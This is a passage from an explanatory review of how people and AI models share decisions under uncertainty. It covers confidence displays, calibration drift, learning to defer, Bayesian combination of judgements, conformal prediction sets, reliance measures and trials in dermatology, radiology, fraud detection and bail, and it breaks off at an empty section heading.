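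Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested learning algorithms on records from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Although alignment was imperfect, algorithms that assumed it had lower regret than one that didn't on every task except the income task. The result may not carry over to doctors, because the algorithms were given the true outcome after every decision, whereas doctors seldom find out what happened to patients who were sent home.

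In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants learned to compensate for an AI that was consistently overconfident or underconfident, but struggled when higher confidence meant a lower chance of being right. This suggests that, for users who get feedback, whether the AI's confidence rises with its accuracy matters more than whether its confidence is too high or too low overall.

### How the AI's confidence affects the person's

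Working with the AI can change the doctor's confidence, which is a further problem for any scheme that relies on it. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to predict incomes from census records. They judged 40 cases alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again. The AI was right on 80% of its cases, with an average confidence of 80.4%. People were right about 64% of the time without its help.

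During the second stage, people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's, but their accuracy didn't change. Their confidence was still closer to the AI's in the third stage, when the AI was no longer involved. This happened whether the AI advised people, shared the decision with them or decided by itself while they watched. Immediate feedback weakened the effect, and people who got it showed no significant lasting change.

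The drift was harmful for most people. In the second stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its 80% took their confidence further from their own accuracy. Among people who used the AI as an adviser, those with worse-calibrated self-confidence rejected more correct advice and had lower final accuracy. This fits Cohen and colleagues' finding that more confident people are less willing to switch to the AI's answer. They also found, in the same experiment, that the AI's explanations raised people's average confidence from 3.6 to 3.8 out of 5, while accuracy stayed at about 49%.

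Li and colleagues suggest pairing overconfident people with a less confident AI. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment that comes close to testing this. Three hundred novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 cells with feedback, 100 with an AI's prediction shown after each judgement, and then 180 with no help.

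The AI classified about 94% of the cells correctly. Its developers had trained it on human probability judgements, so its probabilities were too cautious for its accuracy. A third of the novices saw these original probabilities, a third saw recalibrated ones, and a third saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the cautious, poorly calibrated display improved people's later calibration. Their average squared calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, which means the typical error fell from roughly 25 to 20 percentage points. The error hardly changed in the other two groups.

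The novices were right on about 70% of cells, yet nearly half of their probability estimates were 10% or lower or 90% or higher. The recalibrated AI gave equally extreme probabilities for more than 80% of the cells, which suited its accuracy but gave novices no example of caution. The cautious display made people's estimates less extreme overall, but it didn't help them tell blasts from other cells better than the other displays did. People had copied the AI's general level of certainty without learning which cells were difficult.

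The benefit therefore depends on how well the display suits the learner. The same display might make a skilled pathologist underconfident. The experiment also took place in a single session, so the improvement may not last.

### Should a developer alter the number?

Altered confidence can mislead the person who relies on it. A doctor who reads 96% when the true figure is 90% can't explain the risk accurately to a patient. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge this and say their method is not currently suitable for practical use. They suggest viewing the alteration as a nudge, because people may not fully understand what a figure such as 70% means. Li and colleagues (2024) point to a more serious danger, that someone with a stake in the decision could adjust the confidence to steer users against their own interests.

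*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* argues that the accurate probability should remain available and that any altered version should be explicit and serve a stated purpose. This openness avoids deceiving people, but it may also remove the benefit of altering the probability, since people who learned that an AI was miscalibrated began to distrust its correct answers. That warning described a fault, though, and people might react differently to a notice that the display is deliberately cautious for training.

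Altering the AI's stated confidence can also stop working as users adapt to it. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave no feedback on individual answers and assumed that people's reactions stayed the same. With experience, a doctor may learn to read an exaggerated 96% as 90%, and the exaggeration then has no effect. If the developer later restored the accurate figures, the doctor might discount those too.

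The model's accuracy can also change. In simulations by Vodrahalli and colleagues, exaggerating the AI's confidence added 3.1 points to final accuracy when the advice was right 85% of the time, but only 0.7 points when it was right 75% of the time. They consider the method robust to small changes in accuracy, but Li and colleagues found harm with an AI that was right 70% of the time, which suggests that a larger fall could turn the gain into a loss.

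Correcting for the doctor's own confidence avoids the deception, but the correction also has to be kept up to date. If months of working with the model make the doctor "sure" more often, the 80% shown to sure doctors may become too high. A new doctor may mean something different by "sure". The clinic would need enough labelled cases at every level of confidence, and it would have to explain why two doctors can see different figures for the same rash.

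For now, the clinic should display the ordinary calibrated risk. It can also ask the doctor for a first impression before showing the risk, and record both. Once it has enough outcomes, it can check whether cancer becomes more common as the doctor's suspicion rises among patients with the same stated risk. If so, the doctor has good reason to adjust the model's figure in the direction of their suspicion. If not, the clinic can test a separate correction for each level of suspicion on past cases. The clinic should use a deliberately cautious display only in training sessions, labelled with its purpose.

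## Dividing decisions between the person and the model

Even a good display of uncertainty takes the doctor's time for every patient. A system can instead use uncertainty estimates to decide whether the doctor or the model handles each case, or to combine their judgements into one answer.

### Abstaining below a threshold

The simplest rule is for the model to abstain whenever its confidence is below a threshold. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a reading by a dermatologist, assumed always right, has a loss of 0.1, the threshold should be 90%.

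*Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CARE, which sets a threshold for passing cases to a person that keeps the error rate of the final decisions, human and automated together, below a chosen limit. It also uses each human answer to correct the model, so that fewer cases need a person. These two goals interfere with each other because every correction changes the model that the threshold was meant for, and people answer only the cases they receive, which aren't typical of the rest. CARE reweights past answers to allow for this. On four datasets from language, vision, driving and robotics, it needed 25% to 81% fewer human answers than competing methods.

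CARE also assumes that the person is always right, but dermatologists make mistakes. In the skin-lesion simulation from the first section, setting aside the most uncertain tenth of cases raised the model's accuracy from 92.4% on all cases to 95.1% on the rest, so the model was right on about 68% of the cases set aside. Passing those cases to a dermatologist improves overall accuracy only if the dermatologist gets more than about 68% of them right, which we can't determine from the model's confidence alone.

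### Learning to defer

Learning to defer takes the person's accuracy into account. The system estimates two probabilities for each case and passes it on when

P(the person is right) > P(the model is right).

Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, in *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, note that the calculation can also include a penalty for asking the person. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, the system should ask only when the person's chance of being right exceeds the model's by at least the penalty for asking. When some errors, such as missed cancers, are worse than others, the system should compare expected losses instead.

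| | Model's chance of being right | Dermatologist's chance | Gain from passing the case on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion A | 60% | 62% | 2 points |
| Lesion B | 75% | 95% | 20 points |

*Invented figures.*

If the dermatologist has time for only one of these lesions, abstention sends lesion A, because the model is less confident about it. Learning to defer sends lesion B, where the dermatologist is much more likely to improve on the model.

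A system that defers cases to a dermatologist has to learn from past decisions how likely the dermatologist is to be right. Pearson (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, notes that many methods need every expert's judgement on every training case, which few organisations have. Learned deferral can also pick up the wrong pattern. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025), which used photographs of the retina to detect glaucoma, one learned method mostly deferred images that showed the disease, whether or not the model was likely to get them wrong. Simple uncertainty thresholds did defer the images that the model would have misclassified, although the uncertainty estimates were too low overall. A clinic with few records of its doctors' decisions may therefore do better with a model that simply defers when its uncertainty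 is high.

### When the system can't see why the doctor is right

Suppose the model is right 80% of the time on every kind of case, while the doctor is right 95% of the time on half the cases and 45% on the other half. The doctor's accuracy depends on something the system does not record, such as whether the doctor has known the patient for years.

| | Model | Doctor | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
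| Patients the doctor knows well | 80% | 95% | Doctor |
| Other patients | 80% | 45% | Model |
| What the system sees | 80% | 70% | Model |

*Invented figures, with equal numbers of patients in the first two rows.*

The system estimates that the doctor is right 70% of the time, so it keeps every case and scores 80%. Perfect routing would give the doctor the half of cases on which the doctor is 95% accurate and leave the rest to the model, scoring (95 + 80)/2 = 87.5%. The 70% estimate is perfectly calibrated, and a million more labelled cases would not change it. If the doctor's accuracy were 75% on one half and 65% on the other, the system would lose nothing by keeping every case, because the model would be more accurate on both halves.

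Nalisnick and colleagues prove the general version. Deferral leaves the person's and the model's own calibration intact, because only one of them makes each prediction. But the router, the component that assigns each case, needs estimates fine enough to separate the cases where the person is better from those where the model is. This gets harder as the person's expertise gets more specific, and it becomes impossible when that expertise rests on information the router lacks. At the other extreme, a router that could reproduce all of the person's distinctions might be able to replace the person.

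Nalisnick and colleagues recommend giving the router the model's output as well as the case, which many current designs don't do. This helps the router compare the model with the person but doesn't give it information that only the person has. In the example, the clinic would do better to record how long the doctor has known each patient.

### Combining both predictions by Bayes' rule

If the doctor examines everyone anyway, the clinic can combine the two judgements instead of choosing between them. Kerrigan and colleagues proposed a method in 2021 that needs only the model's probabilities and a record of the person's past errors. Let p be the model's probability of cancer. Let r₁ be how often the doctor has given today's verdict when the lesion was cancer, and r₀ how often when it was benign. Bayes' rule gives

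combined probability = p × r₁ / [p × r₁ + (1 − p) × r₀].

Suppose the doctor has said "cancer" for 90% of past cancers and 20% of past benign lesions.

| Model's probability of cancer | If the doctor says "cancer" | If the doctor says "benign" |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12% | 0.4% |
| 8% | 28% | 1.1% |

*Invented figures.*

In both rows the doctor's verdict determines which side of the 5% referral threshold the patient falls on.

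The formula assumes that, among lesions with the same true diagnosis, the doctor's verdict is unrelated to the model's output. This is doubtful when both are based on the same photograph. In the extreme case, the model's 8% is exactly right given the photograph and the doctor sees nothing else. The verdict then adds no information, so the probability should stay at 8%. But the formula counts the same evidence twice and moves it to 28% or 1.1%, depending on the verdict.

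Nalisnick and colleagues found signs of this in real data. They combined a network's predictions with human labels for distorted photographs, and varied the network's calibration by changing its temperature. The best-calibrated network never produced the best combined predictions. They repeated the test on skin lesions with simulated people. The best-calibrated network gave the most accurate combination when the simulated person had only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, but the worst-calibrated network did when the simulated person was a copy of the network that was given the same image. The method is therefore much better suited to a doctor who adds the patient's history than to one who gives a second opinion on the image.

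A second model can learn not to count evidence twice if it is trained on cases that include the network's output, the doctor's verdict and the true diagnosis. This training requires all three for the same patients, whereas the Bayes formula can use separate records for the doctor and the network.

Both approaches lose the person's calibration. The doctor may consider one lesion 55% likely to be cancer and another 95%, and be right about both figures, but the system receives the word "cancer" each time. If the model's output is the same for both lesions, the combined probability is too, so it can't be right for both. In a simulation by Nalisnick and colleagues, a trained combination had no calibration error within the groups that the model distinguished. Within the groups that the person distinguished, the error was 0.09 when the person and the model had overlapping information and 0.14 when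 their information was independent. Asking for several judgements of the same case, or correcting the model separately for each level of the doctor's confidence as in the previous section, would recover some of the lost calibration.

If the errors of the doctor who is right 70% of the time are unrelated to the model's, Bayes' rule still favours the model, by 63% to 37%, whenever the two disagree on a yes-or-no question. The team's accuracy is therefore 80%, no better than before. But if the doctor can tell which patients are the easy ones and says so, Bayes' rule favours the doctor on that half and the model on the other, and accuracy rises to 87.5%. This requires the doctor to judge every case, which deferral was meant to avoid.

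### Why no fixed rule is always safe

If the clinic skips the records and follows whoever is more confident, this isn't guaranteed to work, even when both the person and the model are calibrated. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers fixed rules that turn two or more calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer. It proves that any such rule that never does worse than the *least* accurate participant must essentially always follow the same participant.

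For example, the clinic's model and doctor each give a probability that a rash is fungal, and the goal is to be right as often as possible.

| Model | Doctor | Rashes | Fungal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 |
| 90% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 90% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 10 | 8 |

*Invented figures, chosen to make the rule fail.*

The doctor and the model are both calibrated. The model gives 100 rashes a 90% chance of being fungal, and 90 of them are. It gives the other 20 a 40% chance, and 8 of them are. The same holds for the doctor. Each alone is right on 102 of the 120 rashes (85%). Following whichever is more confident gives the wrong answer on all 20 rashes where they disagree, and is right on only 92 overall (77%). Averaging their probabilities gives the same answers.

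A calibrated 90% stops being calibrated once we also know what the other participant thinks. In this example, predictions made with 90% confidence are correct 100% of the time when the other participant agrees and 0% of the time when the other disagrees. A clinic with records of both sets of probabilities would notice this, and could get 118 of the 120 right.

The theorem's one exception is a calibrated participant who is completely certain. Following that participant is always safe, because no further information can change a true 0% or 100%. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that one participant make the decisions and the other override only obvious mistakes. But even 95% confidence isn't enough for the guarantee, and it is hard to see how a clinic could verify a literal 100%.

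This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that averaging usually fails. Juries and ensembles often benefit from pooling judgements, which Peng and colleagues attribute either to independent errors or to learning how the participants behave together. We can't assume that a doctor and a model err independently, so the practical lesson is to collect cases that record both predictions and the outcome.

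### Restricting the expert to a set

Another approach requires the expert to choose an answer from a prediction set, which the system builds by a method such as conformal prediction. The expert then doesn't have to judge when to trust the set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) reports a human study in which people who had to choose from the set did better than people who could also pick "Other" and answer freely. Presumably, people with the "Other" option used it too often when the set contained the right answer.

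Restricting experts to the options in a prediction set can also cause mistakes. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) count a case as harm when the expert would have been right alone but is wrong with the system. Suppose the clinic's sets omit the true diagnosis for 100 of 1,000 lesions, and the doctor alone would have got 60 of those right. If the sets also help the doctor avoid 150 mistakes on other lesions, accuracy rises by nine percentage points, but 60 patients get a wrong diagnosis that they would not have got from the doctor alone.

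The clinic can estimate this harm before anyone uses the system, by comparing the doctor's unaided answers with the sets the system would have shown. Straitouri and colleagues then choose how strict the sets may be. With n labelled cases, they require that

(number of harmed cases + 1) / (n + 1)

be no greater than the chosen limit. With 99 cases and a limit of 5%, at most four may be harmed.

This estimate assumes that shortening a set never turns a person's right answer into a wrong one if the set still contains the truth. Nobody can test that for an individual, because the same person can't answer the same case for the first time both with and without help. A weaker assumption, that shorter sets containing the truth don't lower people's success rate, is testable and held in the 2023 study, but it gives only a range for the harm. If the doctor alone is wrong on 200 lesions whose sets contain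 the truth, the harm in the example could be from 6% to 26%.

Straitouri and colleagues tested their method on distorted photographs with 16 possible labels. Every system that restricted people's choices caused some harm, and the most accurate settings exceeded a harm limit of 1%. They treated all mistakes as equally bad, so a clinic would need a stricter version that counts removing "melanoma" from the options as worse than removing "mole".

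### Letting the AI edit the expert's set

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, reverse the order. The expert first lists the plausible answers, and the AI then removes some and adds others. The user sets two limits:

- If the expert's list contains the truth, the AI may remove it in at most a share ε of cases.
- If the list omits the truth, the AI must add it in at least a share 1 − δ of cases.

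Noorani and colleagues prove that the shortest sets meeting both limits come from two thresholds on a single score, 1 minus the probability of a label. One threshold applies to labels on the expert's list and the other to labels not on it. To find the thresholds, the clinic splits its calibration cases by whether the doctor's list contained the true diagnosis, then sets one threshold from each group, much as in ordinary conformal prediction.

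Suppose the resulting rule is to keep a diagnosis the doctor listed if the model gives it a probability of at least 5%, and to add one the doctor didn't list if the model gives it at least 30%. The doctor proposes "mole or basal-cell carcinoma" for both lesions from the section on prediction sets.

| | Mole | Melanoma | Basal-cell carcinoma | Final set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion 1 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.03 | Mole |
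| Lesion 2 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 | Mole, melanoma, basal-cell carcinoma |

*Invented probabilities and thresholds.*

For lesion 2, the system adds melanoma, which the doctor had overlooked, to the list. For lesion 1, it removes a cancer that the doctor suspected, although the model's estimate of the total risk of cancer is 8%. The limit on removing true diagnoses applies on average across all diagnoses, so most of the true diagnoses the system removes could be cancers. A clinic could prevent the system from removing any cancer from the list, but this would make the lists longer.

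In the experiments, the edited sets were shorter than those of the AI alone at similar coverage.

| Task | Person's list | AI alone | Edited set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted photographs | 80%, 2.0 labels | 91%, 1.65 labels | 90%, 1.49 labels |
| Diagnosis with GPT-5 | 87%, 1.95 labels | 93%, 1.95 labels | 93%, 1.65 labels |
| Diagnosis with GPT-4o | 87%, 1.95 labels | 90%, 9.12 labels | 93%, 3.14 labels |

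*Coverage and average size, for lists of the person's two most likely answers.*

The coverage for photographs follows from the settings. People's lists contained the true label 80% of the time. The system kept about 95% of those true labels and recovered about 70% of the missing ones, so coverage was about 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.90. With the weaker GPT-4o, higher coverage required lists longer than the person's own.

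The "human" lists for photographs came from the pooled votes of several participants, and those for diagnoses came from a rule-based system and synthetic patients, not from doctors at work. The experiments measured the sets but not what anyone decided after reading them.

Doctors may change their lists once they know the AI will edit them, for instance by listing fewer diagnoses and leaving the AI to fill the gaps. An online version of the method adjusts a threshold after each case, as adaptive conformal inference does. If the doctor's list contained the true diagnosis, it adjusts the threshold for removals; otherwise, it adjusts the one for additions. Its long-run guarantee doesn't depend on how the doctor behaves, but it requires the true diagnosis for every case.

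*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to conversations. The user defines what counts as harm, such as the AI dropping an answer the person has proposed twice in a row. In tests with simulated users and with paid participants solving picture puzzles, the method stayed within its limits, and changing those limits shifted people's accuracy in predictable ways.

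### Mammography with AI in the uncertain cases

The person, too, can pass a case on. In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues (2026) asked four junior radiologists in Iran to read 300 examinations each, a fifth of them cancer cases. The radiologists read each one alone and then again with the AI's output, and they could mark a reading as uncertain, which they did for about 14% of examinations. Ahmadinejad and colleagues then calculated how several ways of sharing the decision would have performed.

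| Who decides | Cancers detected | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 67.3% | 87.3% |
| Radiologist after seeing the AI's output | 70.5% | 86.5% |
| The same, but the AI decides uncertain cases | 70.5% | 91.1% |
| Whichever of the two is more suspicious | 83.9% | 81.5% |
| AI alone | 80.6% | 75.4% |

*The radiologists' figures take their uncertain readings into account.*

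Letting the AI decide the uncertain cases mainly reduced false alarms. The rise in cancers detected, from 67.3% to 70.5%, was not statistically significant (p = 0.1). The improvement looks much larger if uncertain readings are scored differently, because the radiologists' unaided detection rate is then 54.8%. The paper's abstract lists the 91.1% figure under the "more suspicious" rule, but the results table and discussion list it under the rule for uncertain cases.

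This arrangement avoids the problem of hidden information because the radiologist, who knows things the system can't see, does the routing. But it depends on radiologists knowing when they are likely to be wrong. Under this rule they still missed about 30% of cancers, and the AI could not overrule a reading that a radiologist was sure of.

The "more suspicious" rule catches many of those cancers but recalls more healthy women. Which rule is better depends on how common cancer is. A fifth of the women in this study had cancer, and at that rate the "more suspicious" rule has the lower expected loss if a missed cancer is more than about 3 times as bad as a needless recall. If only one woman in 200 had cancer and the detection rates stayed the same, a missed cancer would have to be about 140 times as bad. The study's ranking of the rules may therefore not hold in ordinary screening, where cancer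 is much rarer. Nobody in the study worked under either rule, and radiologists might mark more cases as uncertain if they knew that the AI would take them.

### Fraud detection when the data shift

A deferral rule learned from past cases can fail when the cases change. This is especially a problem in fraud detection, because fraudsters adapt to whatever the system catches. In *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) argue that a system should switch between deferral policies as its uncertainty changes.

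Pearson's earlier thesis explains how the switch works. The system first uses a form of conformal prediction to check whether a transaction resembles the training data. If it does, learning to defer compares the model's chance of being right with each analyst's. If it doesn't, neither estimate is reliable, so the transaction goes straight to an analyst. A second design keeps a single policy but lowers the model's confidence as transactions get less familiar. Both designs account for the different costs of missed fraud and false alarms, and they never send analysts more cases than they can handle.

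Pearson and colleagues report that both designs outperformed the leading alternatives on fraud data and were better calibrated. The evidence comes from simulated analysts, which are common in this field because real records are scarce. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) introduced a public fraud dataset with 50 synthetic analysts with varied biases for the same reason.

Sending unfamiliar cases to people helps only if people judge them better than the model does. Simulations cannot test this, because their designers decide how well the simulated analysts perform. The invented clinic could test it directly when it buys a new camera. Before sending every unfamiliar photograph to the doctor, it could have the doctor and the model judge the same hundred photographs from that camera, all with biopsy results, and compare how many each gets right.

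## Measuring whether the person and the AI decide better together

Comparing the doctor's accuracy with the model's shows which of them should handle a kind of case. Testing whether an uncertainty display improves the decisions they make together takes an experiment with more conditions.

### Four conditions

A sound test compares four conditions on the same kinds of cases. Leaving one out leaves a question open.

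| Missing condition | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| Person alone | Whether the AI helps at all |
| AI alone | Whether the person adds anything to the AI |
| Person with the prediction only | Whether a gain comes from the uncertainty estimate or from the prediction |
| Person with the prediction and its uncertainty | Whether the display helps, however good the estimates are |

*External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* shows what can be learned from also testing the AI alone. Three radiologists looked for a type of bowel blockage in children's X-rays, with and without the AI's help. With the AI, the share of healthy children they correctly cleared rose from 77% to 93%, but the share of blockages they detected went from 50% to 48%. The AI alone detected 82% of the blockages, so the radiologists must have overruled it on at least 34 of every 100.

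The most important comparison for judging an uncertainty display is with a prediction-only condition, in which people see the AI's predictions without its uncertainty. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells with the AI's uncertainty scores in view and agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses (40%). The scores did not prevent overreliance, but we can't tell from this rate alone whether they reduced it, because the experts might have agreed with as many wrong predictions, or more, without the scores.

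The order of the readings can also distort the comparison, because people may do better on a case the second time they see it. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) analyses data from 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays under three designs. In one design, radiologists got the AI's help on a second reading of the same 50 cases, so the comparison mixes the effects of the AI and the second look. Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, reviewed 34 studies of radiologists with and without AI. Most left a gap of one week to six months between readings, but four let readers revise their answers immediately and four didn't report any precaution. The median study had only five or six readers. On average, AI help raised the share of cancers detected from 67% to 79%, but there were concerns about bias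 in half of the studies.

An immediate revision has the advantage of recording the person's first answer. Adding a control group that takes a second look without the AI would keep this advantage and show how much the second look contributes.

### Accuracy, cost and reliance

Accuracy weights all errors equally. Suppose a doctor makes 100 mistakes on 1,000 lesions with each of two displays. With the first display, 4 of the mistakes are missed cancers and 96 are needless referrals. With the second, the numbers are 20 and 80. Accuracy is 90% with both, but if a needless referral counts as a loss of 1 and a missed cancer as 19, the total loss is 172 with the first display and 460 with the second.

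Neither accuracy nor loss shows how the person used the advice. Rates of overreliance and underreliance are meant to measure this, but Raees and Papangelis point out that the traditional versions include cases where the person agreed with the AI from the start, which provide no evidence about reliance. Newer measures use only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. Relative AI reliance is how often people who were wrong at first switch to correct advice, and relative self-reliance is how often people who were right at first resist wrong advice. Both require a record of the person's first answer.

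*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde et al., 2025) used these measures with 223 dermatologists, who classified skin lesions as benign or malignant before and after seeing an AI's advice. The dermatologists switched to correct advice in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%) and resisted wrong advice in 487 of 569 (86%), giving up a correct answer in the other 82. The net gain was 57 correct answers in about 5,350 judgements, or only one percentage point. Always following the advice would have gained about 15 points. The experimenters controlled when the advice was wrong, so the 15-point figure doesn't describe a real model, but it shows that the small gain came from underreliance.

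### Three doctors with the same accuracy

Suppose three doctors each judge the same 1,000 rashes as fungal or not, with help from the same model. Each doctor alone would be right on 680, and the model alone on 800. Each doctor initially agrees with the model on 600 rashes, and they are right on 540 of these. They disagree on the other 400. The display shows high confidence for 200 of those, and the model is right on 180. It shows low confidence for the remaining 200, and the model is right on 80.

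| | Disagreements in which the doctor followed the model | Wrong advice followed (of 140) | Right advice rejected (of 260) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | All 400 | 140 | 0 | 80% |
| Doctor B | 150 at high confidence | 15 | 125 | 80% |
| Doctor C | 160 at high confidence, 40 at low | 40 | 100 | 80% |
| Ideal user | All 200 at high confidence | 20 | 80 | 84% |

*Invented figures.*

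Doctor A follows the model too often and Doctor B too rarely, yet they are equally accurate. Doctor C follows it as often as the ideal user does, but on the wrong cases.

The ideal user in the last row sees the same two answers and the same confidence as the doctors, knows how often each combination is right, and always makes the best choice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* uses this benchmark to divide a team's shortfall into two parts.

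1. Calculate the ideal user's score, here 84%.
2. Calculate the score of an ideal user who has to follow the AI as often as the doctor did, but can choose the cases. The drop from step 1 is the loss from relying too much or too little.
3. Subtract the doctor's actual score. This remainder is the loss from following the AI on the wrong cases.

For doctors A and B, step 2 gives 80%, so the whole shortfall comes from how often they rely on the model. For doctor C, it gives 84%, so the whole shortfall comes from which cases C relies on the model for. A and B might improve if they learned how their own accuracy compares with the model's, while C needs help telling when the model is likely to be right.

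The benchmark also shows whether a low score comes from a poor signal or from poor use of a good one. If the display had shown the same confidence for every rash, the ideal user would have followed the model every time and scored 80%. Doctor A's behaviour would then have been perfect, and only a better signal could have raised the score. The actual display could therefore add at most 4 percentage points, from 80% to 84%, for someone who chooses between the two answers. Hullman and colleagues recommend this kind of calculation for comparing forms of uncertainty information in advance. A developer with records of doctors' unaided answers could do it before testing the display on anyone.

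*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* applies the method to three published experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and even an ideal user would have done only slightly better than the AI alone, so the experiment had little chance of finding complementarity. In another, which used law school admission questions, the original researchers suspected that explanations had caused overreliance. People did follow the AI too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In the third, on predicting re-arrest, the AI's help improved people's probability estimates but made little difference to their yes-or-no decisions.

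The ideal user's score is hard to estimate when every case is different. A benchmark fitted to the experiment's own data can match each case to its right answer, which sets the standard too high. Grouping similar cases gives a more conservative estimate, and the paper's conclusions held under both methods.

### Why one outcome is a poor test

A sensible decision can turn out badly, as it did for a few of the patients in the first section who were sent home at a 3% risk. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a doctor who reasons correctly that melanoma is the most likely diagnosis, but whose patient turns out to have psoriasis.

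Luck averages out over many patients, so a test can score decisions by their real outcomes if it has enough cases and weights errors by how serious they are. A clinic reviewing a single missed cancer should instead ask what risk the doctor could have known about at the time.

### Testing when some outcomes never arrive

A working clinic can't count the cancers it misses, because of the selective labels problem described earlier. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that a randomised trial can still compare decisions made with and without the AI.

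Suppose the clinic randomly assigns 1,000 patients to a doctor with the display and 1,000 to a doctor without it. With the display, the doctor refers 150 patients, of whom 36 have cancer. Without it, the doctor refers 120, of whom 30 have cancer. The total number of cancers in each group is unknown, but randomisation makes it the same on average. The display therefore seems to have prevented 6 missed cancers and led to 24 more needless referrals, which lowers the loss by 6 × 19 − 24 = 90. The difference in cancers found would typically vary by about eight through chance alone, so a real trial would need many more patients.

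Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a random half of about 1,900 cases, the judge saw an algorithm's risk scores and its recommendation on whether to require cash bail. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 76% of those cases, compared with 70% of the rest, but they weren't significantly more accurate. The algorithm alone tended to do worse than the judge, largely because it recommended cash bail for more people who would not have offended. The judge never saw the recommendation without the scores, so the trial can't show what the scores contributed.

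### The pooled evidence

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, measured in standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). Teams outperformed the better member by 0.46 standard deviations when that was the person, but fell short by 0.54 when it was the AI.

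The same researchers' update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI and uses AI agents to find, read and code the studies. As of October 2026, teams did better than people alone by 0.53, over 1,955 results from 420 papers. They did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone by 0.35, but only 54 experiments, with 171 results, measured the AI alone. The shortfall is larger than in 2024, but we can't conclude that teamwork has got worse, because the margins of error overlap and removing outlying experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20.

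Neither analysis settles whether displaying confidence helps. In the 2024 analysis, teams fell short of the better member by 0.12 in the 101 results where people saw the AI's confidence and by 0.29 in the other 269. The difference was not statistically significant, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers put less emphasis on this question. That advice goes further than the evidence, because if the two groups of results are treated as independent, the data are compatible with anything from a harm of about 0.1 to a benefit of about 0.45. This range includes the benefit of roughly 0.27 that Marusich and colleagues found in a direct comparison of the two conditions. The text of *AutoAnalysis* gives no result for displayed confidence. Raees and Papangelis include displayed uncertainty among the interventions with no effect on appropriate reliance, but they cite only one study for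 this.

These averages also can't show how good an uncertainty estimate has to be. The 2024 analysis recorded only whether people saw the AI's confidence, so it counts a calibrated probability the same as a badly overconfident one. Experiments that displayed confidence may have differed from the rest in their tasks or participants. A shortfall of 0.23 could come from a poor signal or from people using a good signal poorly, and only a comparison with an ideal user would show which.

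### Trials with working professionals

Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people. The studies of uncertainty displays with professionals are mostly small, and some don't measure decisions. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed an AI's outlines of diseased areas on spinal scans. With uncertainty information, they rated their trust in the outlines at 3.8 out of 5 instead of 3.2, and took 39 seconds per review instead of 45. Neither result shows that they made better decisions, because they could have put more trust in inaccurate outlines or missed errors while reviewing faster.

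*Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* measured experts' diagnostic accuracy on 200 cases. With help from a language model trained to recognise diagnostic uncertainty, experts became 10.7% better at recognising it themselves, but their diagnoses did not become substantially more accurate. The model had disagreed with 28 of their 38 wrong initial diagnoses and only 14 of their 162 right ones. Its disagreement was therefore a good warning of error, but did not by itself give experts the right diagnosis.

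A trial can also test whether the AI makes physicians' confidence more accurate. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026), a randomised trial, measured this with the average absolute difference between a physician's confidence and the result, counted as 1 for a right diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, but this measure rewards overconfidence. A physician who is right 75% of the time scores 0.375 by honestly stating 75% and 0.25 by always stating 100%. The Brier score is the safer choice because it gives the honest physician the better score, 0.19 compared with 0.25.

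None of these results comes from comparing all four conditions. For a display like the clinic's, the prediction-only condition is the most important to add, because a doctor who buys the model will see its prediction anyway.

### What reporting guidelines ask for

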